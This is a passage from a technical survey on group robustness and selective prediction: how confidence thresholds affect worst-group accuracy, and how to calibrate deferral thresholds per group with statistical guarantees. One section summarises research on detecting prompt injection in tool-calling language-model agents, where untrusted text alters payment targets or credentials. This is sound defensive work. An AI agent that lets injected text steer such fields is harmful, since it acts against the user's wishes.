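In the survey data, group size may have been a poor guide to which groups had the lowest accuracy. If Ramesh and colleagues number the countries in the order they list them, the two groups with the lowest initial accuracy were Egypt and Japan. Both had more examples than India or China, so inverse-size weights would have given them less weight per example. The robust objective raised their weight.

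But weights that account for difficulty can still stay constant during training. When training changes only the model's last layer, Ramesh and colleagues' loss is convex. As with group DRO on other convex losses, the robust solution then also minimises the average loss under some fixed weights, which the minimax procedure can find.

DoReMi is a practical example because only a proxy model, not the large model, trains on a minimax objective. A billion-parameter proxy had a higher loss on all 22 sources than an ordinarily trained model of the same size. It therefore failed to minimize its worst-case excess loss, which would have been zero if it had matched the reference model. Its source weights, averaged over training, still improved an ordinary billion-parameter model on 19 of the 22 sources.

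A fair test of a minimax objective would therefore include two controls with the same tuning budget. One gives every group equal weight. The other trains a new model from the start, with each group's weight fixed at its average from the minimax run. If this second control matches the minimax model, the benefit comes from the mix of groups, and a developer can keep the simpler training procedure. If it does worse, changing the weights during training has a separate benefit, as one might expect when the groups themselves change, as Panaganti and colleagues' difficulty bins do.

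## What a single confidence threshold does to the worst group

Someone who can't retrain a model can still choose how confident it must be before the system acts. If most mistakes happen at low confidence, deferring the doubtful cases should make the remaining answers more reliable for everyone. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets. Deferring made the remaining answers more reliable on average in all five, but often not for the worst group.

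### Results on five datasets

They trained ERM models on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CivilComments and CheXpert-device, and used one threshold for all groups in each dataset. The attribute in their version of CivilComments is whether a comment mentions Christianity. CheXpert-device is a set of chest X-rays, subsampled so that the presence of a support device, such as a chest tube, matches the diagnosis of pleural effusion in 90% of training images. Patients with pleural effusion but no device are the smallest group, with 5,467 of the 112,100 training images.

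As the threshold rose, average accuracy on the accepted cases improved on every dataset. The worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every case, did much less well:

- On CelebA, its accuracy fell as the model deferred more. Within this group, higher confidence went with a higher chance of being wrong.
- On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, its accuracy rose over some ranges of coverage and fell over others, with little overall gain.
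- On MultiNLI, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% between full and 50% coverage, while that of the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Even on MultiNLI, deferral widened the gap between those two groups from 12 points to 20. It cut the worst group's error rate by less than a third and the other group's by more than three quarters.

The choice of confidence score doesn't explain these results. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off and treats close agreement between the runs as confidence. The patterns were similar, and the worst group did slightly worse.

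### How deferral can lower a group's accuracy

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 minority cases and 870 of 900 majority cases right. At some threshold, the system accepts 20 right and 20 wrong answers on minority cases, and 800 right and 5 wrong answers on majority cases.

| | Minority | Majority | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no deferral | 60% | 96.7% | 93% |
| Coverage at the threshold | 40% | 89.4% | 84.5% |
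| Accuracy on accepted cases | 50% | 99.4% | 97% |

Overall accuracy rises by four points while minority accuracy falls by ten. The system makes 20 mistakes on minority cases instead of 40, because deferring a case can't add a mistake. But when it acts on a minority case, it is now as likely to be wrong as right, and 20 of its 25 remaining mistakes are on minority cases.

Jones and colleagues explain such results with the margin distribution. The margin of a case is the model's confidence if its answer is right, and minus the confidence if its answer is wrong. A confident mistake therefore has a large negative margin, and a threshold $\tau$ defers every case whose margin lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of margins within a group, the group's accuracy on accepted cases is

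$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{1 - F(\tau) + F(-\tau)}.$$

For the minority, 20% of margins are above $\tau$ and 20% are below $-\tau$, which gives 50%. The threshold defers two thirds of the group's right answers (40 of 60) but only half of its wrong ones (20 of 40). In general, a small increase in the threshold raises a group's accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. With $f$ for the density of margins, that condition is

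$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \ge \frac{f(\tau)}{1 - F(\tau)}.$$

### When accuracy must rise or fall

Jones and colleagues prove that a group's accuracy at full coverage determines the direction of change if its margin distribution is symmetric around its mean and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of $F$ is concave below the mean. Under these conditions, raising the threshold never lowers the group's accuracy if its full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, and never improves it if its full-coverage accuracy is below 50%. Normal distributions meet both conditions, as do symmetric mixtures of two normal distributions with the same variance.

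For example, suppose two groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1 and −0.25. At a threshold of 1, accuracy rises from 84% to 96% in the first group and falls from 40% to 32% in the second. The CelebA result fits this pattern, since the worst group's accuracy started below 50%.

Real margins are often lopsided, and the theorem extends to only some of these cases. Skewing a symmetric distribution to the right preserves a rise in accuracy, and skewing it to the left preserves a fall. The theorem doesn't cover groups with an accuracy above 50% and a long left tail of confident mistakes. The worst groups on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device are like this, and their accuracy first rose and then fell as coverage shrank. The minority group in the example must also break one of the theorem's conditions, because its accuracy starts at 60% and still falls.

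An accuracy above 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that deferral will help a group. Jones and colleagues also leave open which kinds of data and training produce the harmful margin distributions, so the theorem can explain a measured curve but can't replace the measurement.

### The group-agnostic reference

A group with lower accuracy before deferral will usually still have lower accuracy after it. To separate this existing disparity from what the threshold adds, Jones and colleagues compare each system with a *group-agnostic reference*, which accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the system but picks them at random.

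In the example, the system accepts 820 of the 930 right answers (88%) and 25 of the 70 wrong ones (36%). If it accepted minority answers at the same two rates, it would accept about 53 right ones and 14 wrong ones, an accuracy of 79%. The actual threshold gives the minority an accuracy of 50%, much lower than deferral of the same overall quality could achieve.

The comparison is fair because the model's answers, the overall accuracy and the overall coverage are the same, and only the distribution of deferrals differs. The reference accepts 67% of minority cases and 86% of majority cases because the minority has more wrong answers to defer, so the comparison doesn't require equal coverage. Nobody could deploy the reference, since it requires knowing which answers are right.

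On the worst group, the ERM models fell well short of this reference. Jones and colleagues show why it is hard to match when the groups start far apart. If the worst group's accuracy is between 50% and that of the other groups, a system can match the reference at every threshold only if

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{1 - A_{\text{others}}(0)}{1 - A_{\text{worst}}(0)}.$$

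The left side compares how densely the two groups' margins cluster around zero, where the model is least sure. The right side is the ratio of the error rates at full coverage, which in the example is 3.3% to 40%, or one twelfth. The minority's margins would therefore have to be at least 12 times as dense around zero as the majority's. The model would need to be unsure about the minority, but in these datasets it was often confidently wrong.

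### Applying the threshold to a group DRO model

Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models trained by group DRO. These models had similar accuracies across groups at full coverage. Deferring more cases now consistently improved worst-group accuracy, at a rate close to that of the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

Two other groups, both in MultiNLI, were exceptions. Their accuracy fell at about 20% overall coverage, where the system accepted less than 1% of their cases. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples from these groups with the most confident predictions and found that 17 had the wrong label. A drop in accuracy at very low coverage may therefore reflect errors in the test data.

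The improvement came from a change in the margins. In the experiments, the worst group's margin distribution ended up much closer to the average one under group DRO than under ERM, but group DRO's objective contains only the training loss and doesn't guarantee this. The group DRO models also used a much stronger penalty on large weights for the image datasets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Methods that need less compute to even out group accuracies, such as last-layer retraining, might work as well, but Jones and colleagues didn't test them.

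They caution that group labels for the training data are not always available. Recalibrating the model's probabilities doesn't require these labels, but it is unlikely to help. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that the usual recalibration methods have little effect on selective accuracy because they rarely change how the model ranks its cases. If 90% confidence becomes 75% and the other values shift without changing the order, an 80% coverage target still selects the same cases. Improving selective accuracy requires a score that ranks the cases differently.

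Another option is to defer some confident predictions as well. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first looks for subgroups that the classifier appears to treat unfavourably. For a person in one of these subgroups, it compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group. If the difference is large, the method can send even a confident prediction to a reviewer, together with the reason. It also reverses some predictions that look both unfair and uncertain. The method needs data on sensitive attributes such as sex or race.

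### Unequal deferral rates in recent studies

Accuracy on accepted cases doesn't show how often each group gets an answer. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) measured that frequency on Waterbirds with three pretrained models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. The study set one threshold for each model to target 80% coverage, and tried two confidence scores. The first is the difference between the model's scores for the two classes, which ranks images in the same order as the probability of the preferred answer. The second is only the raw score of the preferred class.

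| Model and confidence score | Overall coverage | Coverage of least-covered group | Overall error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, difference | 80.3% | 67.0% | 9.8% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP, raw score | 79.9% | 75.7% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| LAION CLIP, difference | 81.9% | 59.9% | 7.3% | 25.7% |
| LAION CLIP, raw score | 79.7% | 75.7% | 9.2% | 25.4% |
| SigLIP, difference | 80.5% | 64.9% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
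| SigLIP, raw score | 81.3% | 75.1% | 3.0% | 7.1% |

With the difference score, the least-covered group's coverage is 13 to 22 points below the average. For OpenAI CLIP, the worst group's error is also higher than that of the group-agnostic reference, at 28.1% compared with 22.7%. This seems to be partly because the score measures whether the bird and its background agree. When Sahoo and colleagues put the same bird on a different type of background, the score changed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as when they used another background of the same type. They caution that image-editing artefacts limit what this shows about causes.

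The raw score spread deferrals more evenly but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points, with no clear change for the worst group. But on NICO++, whose groups are six photographic contexts, it raised error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues also tried mixing random numbers into the difference score, which evens out coverage by making deferral less informative. For OpenAI CLIP on NICO++, a noisy score beat the raw score, since its coverage gap was no wider and its overall error no higher. Equal coverage is therefore a poor goal on its own, because deferring cases at random would achieve it.

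Unequal deferral also affects the people who receive the cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the rare class. At a 90% coverage target, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class, compared with about 10% of all cases. That may be desirable if a radiologist handles those cases better than the model.

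But a skewed set of deferred cases can make reviewers less accurate. In a second experiment, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to each classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not. Participants who saw a heavily skewed mix were less accurate on the more common class than those who saw a balanced mix, whichever class was more common. An exploratory analysis suggests that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. The participants were not experts and the images were not medical, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown. The result still casts doubt on the common assumption that a reviewer's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the system defers.

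If nobody reviews the deferred cases, they disappear from the results. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked language models to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. The models had no explicit threshold but could decline by refusing or answering "Unknown". Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters and got 89.3% of those right. A conventional classifier was right on 78.5% of all voters, but on 94.1% of the half it was most confident about. Much of Haiku's apparent advantage therefore came from declining hard cases. Its "Unknown" answers fell disproportionately on older Black voters, so its labels overstated the 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years.

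Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a formally neutral threshold can also be unlawfully discriminatory under United Kingdom law if it sends one group more often to slower, unaided human review. They base their analysis on hypothetical credit and reoffending models. They consider it legally safer to show the reviewer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but say it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions.

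### Checking a threshold before deployment

The basic check is to measure accuracy and coverage for every group at each candidate threshold:

1. Add a group label to every case in the calibration set, and take extra cases from small groups if necessary.
2. At each candidate threshold, including one that accepts everything, count the right answers, wrong answers and deferrals in each group.
3. Calculate each group's accuracy and coverage, and the accuracy it would have under the group-agnostic reference.
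4. Plot these figures across the whole range of thresholds, because a group's accuracy can rise at first and then fall.

The check should cover every group, since the worst group at full coverage may not be the worst after deferral, and it needs enough accepted cases. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error, with a 95% interval, only if the system accepts at least 25 of the group's cases. Even with 25 cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of eight points. In the earlier example, 20 right answers out of 40 give an interval of about 35% to 65%. The whole interval is below the reference's 79%, but it includes the original 60%, so a sample of this size couldn't establish that deferral had lowered the group's accuracy.

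If a group's accuracy keeps falling as the threshold rises, a stricter threshold is the wrong remedy, and the model or its confidence score needs to change. If accuracy rises but coverage drops sharply, the group's outcomes depend mostly on the reviewers who handle its deferred cases, so their accuracy and workload on those cases also need measuring. Separate thresholds can hold every group to the same error limit, but *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that groups with higher error rates will still receive fewer answers.

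## Calibrating a deferral threshold for every group or a nearby distribution

Counting each group's mistakes on a calibration set shows how a deferral threshold performed on those cases. A guarantee about future cases must also account for chance variation in the calibration set, and the standard guarantees cover only the average over all groups.

### How much error an average can hide

Suppose the average error is at most $a$ and a group makes up a share $\pi_g$ of cases. The errors of the other groups can't be negative, so $\pi_g R_g \le a$, which gives

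$$R_g \le \frac{a}{\pi_g}.$$

A group reaches this bound when all the mistakes fall on its cases. With an average limit of 1%, a group that makes up 12% of cases can have an error rate of about 8%.

When a system defers, the highest error rate a group can have at a given overall error rate depends on the group's share of accepted cases, which may be much smaller than its share of all cases. In the earlier example with 100 minority and 900 majority cases, the system accepted 845 cases, only 40 of them from the minority. It made 25 mistakes on the accepted cases, an overall error rate of 3%. Twenty of those mistakes were on minority cases, an error rate of 50%, but all 25 could have been, which would have raised the minority's error rate to 62.5% without changing the overall rate.

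*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) studies this problem in language-model agents that act by calling tools. Each call has several fields, such as the account and amount in a payment. Each field has a role, such as the target of the action, a credential or ordinary content. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced the field, and the system accepts the field if the score is low enough. A violation is an accepted field that untrusted text has changed against the user's wishes.

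Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields allows a violation rate of up to about 8% among target fields. Their share ranged from 6% to 21% between models, so the rate allowed among target fields ranges from 17% down to 5%. On a second benchmark, a single threshold kept the violation rate across all fields at 2.9%, within its 10% budget, but accepted every manipulated target field.

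### Why average data can't certify a rare group

A stricter average budget can protect a rare group, but it does so inefficiently. Rahman and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that cannot be told apart using only the scores and the average loss of each call.

For example, suppose every call has eight fields, one of them a target, and 2% of calls contain one manipulated field. The manipulated field is always ordinary content in the first situation and always the target in the second, and the scores have the same distribution in both. If the system accepts half of the affected calls, the average violation rate across all fields is $0.02 \times 0.5 / 8 = 0.125\%$ in both situations, but the violation rate for targets is zero in the first and 1% in the second.

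More calibration data wouldn't help, because the two situations produce the same data. Guaranteeing at most 1% for targets therefore requires holding the average to 0.125% in both, even though the targets in the first situation were never at risk. In general, guaranteeing a limit $\alpha$ for a group of share $\pi_g$ from average data alone requires holding the average to $\alpha \pi_g$. Recording each field's role would distinguish the two situations.

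Rahman and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of six language models. With a 1% budget for target fields, separate thresholds for each role gave violation rates of 0.0–0.3% across the models. They also tried four ways of setting a single threshold, including giving more weight to rare roles. Each exceeded the budget on at least one model, with violation rates of up to 3.2% for the best two and 21.2% for the worst.

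With separate thresholds, agents completed only 9.4–14.9% of their tasks when the system rejected every call with a flagged field, compared with an average of 35.1% without thresholds. These results come from a detector that had access to the attacker's text, which a real system would not. With a usable detector and a 2% budget, violation rates stayed at or below 0.2%, so the calibration also worked with a weaker score. But the separate thresholds blocked or altered 30.6% of legitimate fields, compared with 16.4% for a single calibrated threshold. Some of the extra safety therefore comes from accepting less, and the study doesn't compare the methods at equal coverage.

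Another experiment suggests that separating the roles mattered more than the statistical correction. When thresholds were applied unchanged to new models and attacks, separate thresholds met a 2% budget in every condition, with or without the correction, while single thresholds met it in 58–66% of conditions. After recalibration on the new data, the correction raised the success rate of separate thresholds from 89.4% to 97.5%.

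### Setting a threshold for each group

The per-group procedure uses a ceiling $r$ on each group's selective risk and a total failure probability $\delta$, which is the chance that at least one group's true error rate exceeds the ceiling despite passing the test. With $m$ groups, the steps are:

1. Give each group a failure probability of $\delta/m$. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works because the chance of any failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.
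2. At a candidate threshold, count the group's accepted calibration cases, $n$, and the mistakes among them, $k$.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the error rate $u$ at which $k$ or fewer mistakes would have a probability of exactly $\delta/m$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \frac{\delta}{m}$$

4. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is at most $r$. If no threshold passes, defer all of the group's cases or pool it with another group.

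If there are no mistakes, the equation reduces to $(1-u)^n = \delta/m$, so the number of accepted cases has to be at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{-\ln(1-r)}.$$

With five groups and a total failure probability of 5%, each group gets 1%. A group with no mistakes then needs 44 accepted cases to certify an error rate of 10%, and 459 to certify 1%. Every mistake raises the requirement, as the third column shows:

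| Ceiling | Mistakes | Accepted cases for a 99% guarantee | Group cases for a guarantee in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 44 | 9 |
| 10% | 1 | 64 | 19 |
| 10% | 2 | 81 | 29 |
| 1% | 0 | 459 | 99 |
| 1% | 1 | 662 | 199 |
| 1% | 2 | 838 | 299 |

A group whose observed error rate is half the ceiling needs even more cases. For a 10% ceiling, 200 accepted cases with 10 mistakes are enough, which means labelling 400 cases if the system accepts only half of the group's cases.

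Adding groups raises the number of accepted cases each group needs only slowly, because $m$ appears inside a logarithm. With 50 groups instead of five, a group with no mistakes needs 66 accepted cases instead of 44 to meet the 10% ceiling. The total across all groups rises much faster, from 220 accepted cases to 3,300.

The Waterbirds validation set, for example, has 133 waterbirds on land. With four groups, a system that accepted all 133 could certify a 10% ceiling on this group's error rate only if it made at most five mistakes, an observed error rate of 3.8%. It couldn't certify a 1% ceiling even with no mistakes, because that takes 437 accepted cases.

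### Guarantees that hold only on average

The last column of the table comes from conformal risk control, the method that Rahman and colleagues use for their main results. It picks the loosest threshold at which

$$\frac{k(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

Here $n$ counts all of the group's calibration cases, whether accepted or deferred, and $k(\tau)$ counts those the system accepts and gets wrong. The added 1 allows for the next case being such a mistake. Even with no mistakes, the smallest limit the method can certify is $1/(n+1)$, so 99 cases with no accepted mistakes are enough to certify a 1% limit.

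This guarantee is easier to meet because it is weaker. It keeps the violation rate at or below $\alpha$ only on average over all possible calibration sets. As Long and colleagues explain, some calibration sets can therefore give rates above the limit as long as others give rates low enough to offset them. For example, if the true rate at some threshold is 2%, a set of 99 cases will still contain no violations 13.5% of the time, and the threshold will pass for a limit of 1%. A hospital calibrates its system once and has to use the result, so the stronger guarantee is usually the relevant one.

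The two columns also describe different error rates. Suppose the system accepts 20 of a group's 1,000 cases and gets 10 of those 20 wrong. The share of the group's cases that it accepts and gets wrong is 1%, but its selective risk is 50%. The first rate can be low even when the system's answers are very unreliable, if it rarely answers.

Some groups are too small for either guarantee. Credential fields were so rare in Rahman and colleagues' data that each calibration set had between 0 and 22 of them, depending on the model and the split. They therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a 1% limit possible for the pool. But the concentration bound also applies inside the pool. For GPT-4o, about 15 of roughly 500 pooled fields were credentials, so a pooled limit of 1% still allows a violation rate of about a third among credentials. The researchers observed no credential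 violations and describe the role as controlled in their tests but not certified. Pooling the data from all six models would give about 91 credential fields, enough to certify a limit of only about 3% with 95% confidence. Certifying 1% would take about 300.

### Searching many thresholds

The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a threshold chosen before looking at the mistakes. Testing many thresholds and choosing the loosest that passes makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. If 100 unsafe thresholds each had an independent 2% chance of passing, at least one would pass 87% of the time. The real increase in risk is smaller but not zero, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases.

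Whether a search over thresholds needs correcting depends on which error rate is used. The share of all cases that the system accepts and gets wrong cannot fall as the threshold loosens, and Rahman and colleagues use this to prove that the search is safe for their measure. The search can select an unsafe threshold only if the data also look safe at the point where the true rate first exceeds the limit, and the bound already limits the chance of this.

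Selective risk doesn't always rise as the threshold loosens, because loosening it adds right answers as well as wrong ones. Jones and colleagues found groups whose accuracy rose over some ranges of coverage and fell over others. Unsafe thresholds may therefore fall in several separate ranges, each with its own chance of passing.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study conformal risk control when the loss can rise or fall as the threshold increases. They show that searching $m$ thresholds with $n$ calibration cases can raise the expected loss above its target by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$, and that this rate can't be improved for the selection rule they analyze. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, their upper bound on the excess is 5.6 percentage points, more than half of a 10% target. The result concerns a loss averaged over all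 cases, so it doesn't directly provide a correction for selective risk.

One remedy is to divide the failure probability among thresholds as well as groups. With five groups and 100 thresholds, each test gets 0.01%, and the minimum sizes double, to 88 accepted cases for a 10% ceiling and 917 for 1%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure also divides the failure probability, but it tries far fewer thresholds. An alternative that needs fewer cases is to fix an order in advance, from strict to loose, and stop at the first threshold that fails. This requires no division among thresholds, because the procedure can get past the first unsafe threshold only if that threshold passes by luck. The starting threshold must be loose enough to accept the minimum number of cases, or the procedure will stop at once.

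### Hierarchical group calibration

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, another preprint from July 2026, applies group thresholds to multiple-choice questions. The main tests use ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, and three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers divided the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's confidence. In each of 500 trials, they randomly split the questions in half, set the thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% on answered questions, allowing a 5% chance of missing this target.

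They first calibrated a single threshold on equal shares of the three groups, then tested it on a mix with 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy questions. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%, so many of its violations must have been small. With a separate threshold for each group, the error rate exceeded 10% in 0% of trials for Qwen and Llama and 11% for Gemma.

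Those separate thresholds were independent of each other. The hierarchical method adds a Bonferroni correction and a fallback. It first applies the threshold of the question's own group, and if that group has no certified threshold or its threshold rejects the question, it tries one for all questions together. Because the fallback sees only questions that the group thresholds left unanswered, the method calibrates it on such questions. The researchers compared this method with a single threshold without changing the mix:

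| Model | Coverage, single threshold | Coverage, hierarchical | Trials over 10% error, single threshold | Trials over 10% error, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The method had no observed violations for two of the models, but it answered far fewer questions. Its average error rate for Qwen was 1.8%, less than a fifth of the budget. Qwen's coverage fell by 37 points. The Bonferroni correction accounts for about 11 of those points, and the group structure and fallback account for the rest.

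Zero violations in 500 independent trials would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. These trials all reuse the same 1,172 questions, so the uncertainty about new questions is larger.

The comparison also doesn't show whether a stricter single threshold would have worked as well as using groups. To check, the researchers gave a single threshold the same coverage as the hierarchical method and counted how often the worst group exceeded 10%. For Qwen, this happened 1.0% of the time with either method, and for Llama, 2.0% with the single threshold and 2.2% with the hierarchical one. Only Gemma under the shifted mix showed a noticeable difference, 8.6% against 5.4%. The hierarchical method does find a safe level of coverage automatically, and the researchers used that level to set the single threshold.

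This near-tie is unsurprising because the easy, medium and hard questions are three bands of the same confidence score that the threshold uses. A single threshold already accepts all of the easy band and part of the medium band. Groups such as waterbirds on land, where a model can be confidently wrong, are a harder test.

The researchers partly addressed this by using a different model's confidence to define difficulty. After the mix changed, a single threshold still exceeded the budget in 31–39% of trials, compared with 2–7% for independent group thresholds, so the single threshold's weakness isn't due only to the original grouping. But this experiment didn't include the hierarchical method, and its groups still came from a model's score rather than an attribute such as a patient's sex or the presence of a chest tube.

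The results on a second dataset, MMLU-Pro, are much weaker. Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of its questions wrong, and no useful threshold could meet a 10% limit, so they deferred every question. Llama answered some questions, but its worst group exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points.

The formal guarantee also has gaps. The method searches 100 thresholds for each group but divides the failure probability only among the groups, and its proof applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the selected threshold as though it had been fixed in advance. Because selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold increases, the proof needs to correct for the search. The missing correction may help explain why even the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9–11% of unshifted trials when the target was 5%. The preprint attributes this to the small calibration set, but the bound already accounts for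 sample size. Chance variation in the test half probably contributed as well, because a threshold with a true error rate of 9% will sometimes have a measured error rate above 10% on a few hundred questions.

The version used in the experiments also uses the same data to set the group thresholds and the fallback. The researchers estimate that this adds less than one percentage point to the failure probability on average, but it could add 34 points in the worst case on ARC. Using separate data for each level avoids the problem but reduces coverage by 0.6 to 5.5 points.

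Finally, the fallback's certificate covers the pool of all questions that reach it. A hard question that the system answers through the fallback has only this pooled protection, so the concentration bound applies to it as it did to credentials.

### Balls around the calibration distribution

Group thresholds protect against a change in the mix of groups, provided that the cases within each group stay the same. This condition can fail even when the questions don't change. In tests of the hierarchical method, Qwen's error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3% when the threshold was set with one prompt and the model was then asked to reason before answering. To allow for such changes, one can calibrate the threshold against every distribution in a ball around the calibration distribution.

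The simplest version uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. Accepting a case and getting it wrong is one such event, so if its probability is at most $a$ under the calibration distribution, it is at most $a + d$ under any distribution within distance $d$. To keep this probability at or below 10% for every distribution within a distance of 5%, one calibrates to 5%.

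Selective risk is more sensitive, because the denominator contains only accepted cases. If coverage is $c$ and selective risk is $r$, the worst change turns right answers into wrong ones among the accepted cases, which gives a selective risk of

$$r + \frac{d}{c}.$$

At 50% coverage, a distance of 5% can raise selective risk from 10% to 20%.

These bounds are often far too pessimistic. Moving from equal thirds to the 50–33–17 mix gives a total variation distance of about 17%, which exceeds the 10% budget, so the only certified rule would be to defer everything. Yet Qwen's average error rate with a single threshold rose only from 7.0% to 9.9% under this shift. Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap when they gradually added noise to their detector's scores. A fixed threshold for each role stayed within its 2% budget until the distance reached about 41%, where the bound would have allowed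 a violation rate of 43%.

A conformal method by Cauchois and colleagues guarantees coverage over an f-divergence ball rather than a total variation ball. Coverage has a different meaning there, namely the probability that a set of possible answers contains the right one. The same approach can control the share of accepted mistakes in deferral. By the earlier formula, the worst-case share over a chi-square ball is $p + \sqrt{\rho\, p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share under the calibration distribution. Setting this equal to the largest share allowed and solving for $p$ gives the budget to use in calibration.

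Several balls can be compared by the average budget that they leave if the worst-case share of accepted mistakes is to stay at 10%:

| Distributions to guard against | Average budget for calibration |
|---|---|
| Calibration distribution only | 10% |
| Total variation distance up to 5% | 5% |
| Chi-square ball, radius 0.1 | 3.9% |
| Every subpopulation with at least 12% of cases | 1.2% |
| Chi-square ball, radius 1 | 0.8% |

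Each of these robust rules is an ordinary threshold with a smaller budget because, as Hu and colleagues showed, the worst-case zero–one loss over such a ball depends only on the average error. Using the ball can make the system more cautious overall, but not specifically for the group that needs it. The row for subpopulations applies the concentration bound in reverse, with the same factor of 12% by which Rahman and colleagues had to shrink the budget for targets because they used average data. For selective risk, the same reasoning applies to a ball around the accepted cases.

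### Small changes to every case

Wasserstein balls differ in that they allow the cases themselves to change, not just their frequencies. Using one for deferral starts with a score $s$, the negative of the previous section's margin, which equals the confidence of a wrong answer or minus the confidence of a right one. The system accepts a case and gets it wrong exactly when $s \ge \tau$. Setting $\tau$ at the $(1-a)$-quantile of $s$, the value that only a share $a$ of cases exceed, therefore limits such mistakes to that share.

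Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, let every case move by up to $\varepsilon$ and a share $\rho$ of cases change in any way. In a hospital, the first change might represent slightly different image contrast from a new scanner, and the second a small number of patients unlike any in the calibration set. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives a total variation ball, and setting $\rho = 0$ gives the Wasserstein ball that limits how far any single case may move.

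For changes measured on the score, they prove that the worst-case quantile has a simple form:

$$\text{worst-case quantile at level } (1-a) \;=\; \text{ordinary quantile at level } (1-a+\rho) \;+\; \varepsilon$$

To set a deferral threshold, we subtract the share $\rho$ from the error limit and add the distance $\varepsilon$ to the threshold that meets the reduced limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, with $\rho = 2\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the system accepts and gets wrong 3% of calibration cases at a threshold of 1.4, we use 1.5 instead. If $\rho$ is as large as the original limit, the reduced limit leaves no room for error. The formula describes a known distribution, so a threshold based on a finite calibration set also needs an allowance for sampling error.

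Unlike the balls in the table, this ball accounts for near misses, which are wrong answers that score just below the threshold and would cross it if the scores changed slightly. The calculation still pools all groups, so a group with many near misses gets specific protection only if one repeats the calculation within that group.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is easier on the score than on the input. Aolaritei and colleagues show that if moving an input by one unit never changes the score by more than $k$ units, a radius of $\varepsilon$ on inputs becomes at most $k\varepsilon$ on scores. For a large neural network, nobody may know a useful value of $k$. A hospital could instead scan the same patients on both machines and measure how much the scores differ.

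### Choosing the radius

A radius can cover sampling error, future change or both, and formulas exist mainly for sampling error. For scores between two fixed limits, Long and colleagues give a Wasserstein radius that contains the true distribution with probability $1 - \beta$:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2n}}$$

Here $b$ is the lowest value of the score's probability density between the limits. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.043 if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the density drops to 0.1 anywhere in that range, the radius is 0.43. Nobody knows $b$ in practice, so people usually tune the radius on validation data, and the formal guarantee no longer applies.

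A conformal correction handles the same sampling error by changing the budget instead of the threshold, so it doesn't need $b$. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the simplest formula lowers a 10% budget to about 6.1% for any distribution, while an exact binomial calculation lowers it only to about 8.4%. Long and colleagues therefore treat the conformal method as the default when there is no shift. They find a tuned Wasserstein radius more useful when calibration cases are few and high scores are widely spaced, because the conformal threshold can jump a long way or become infinite.

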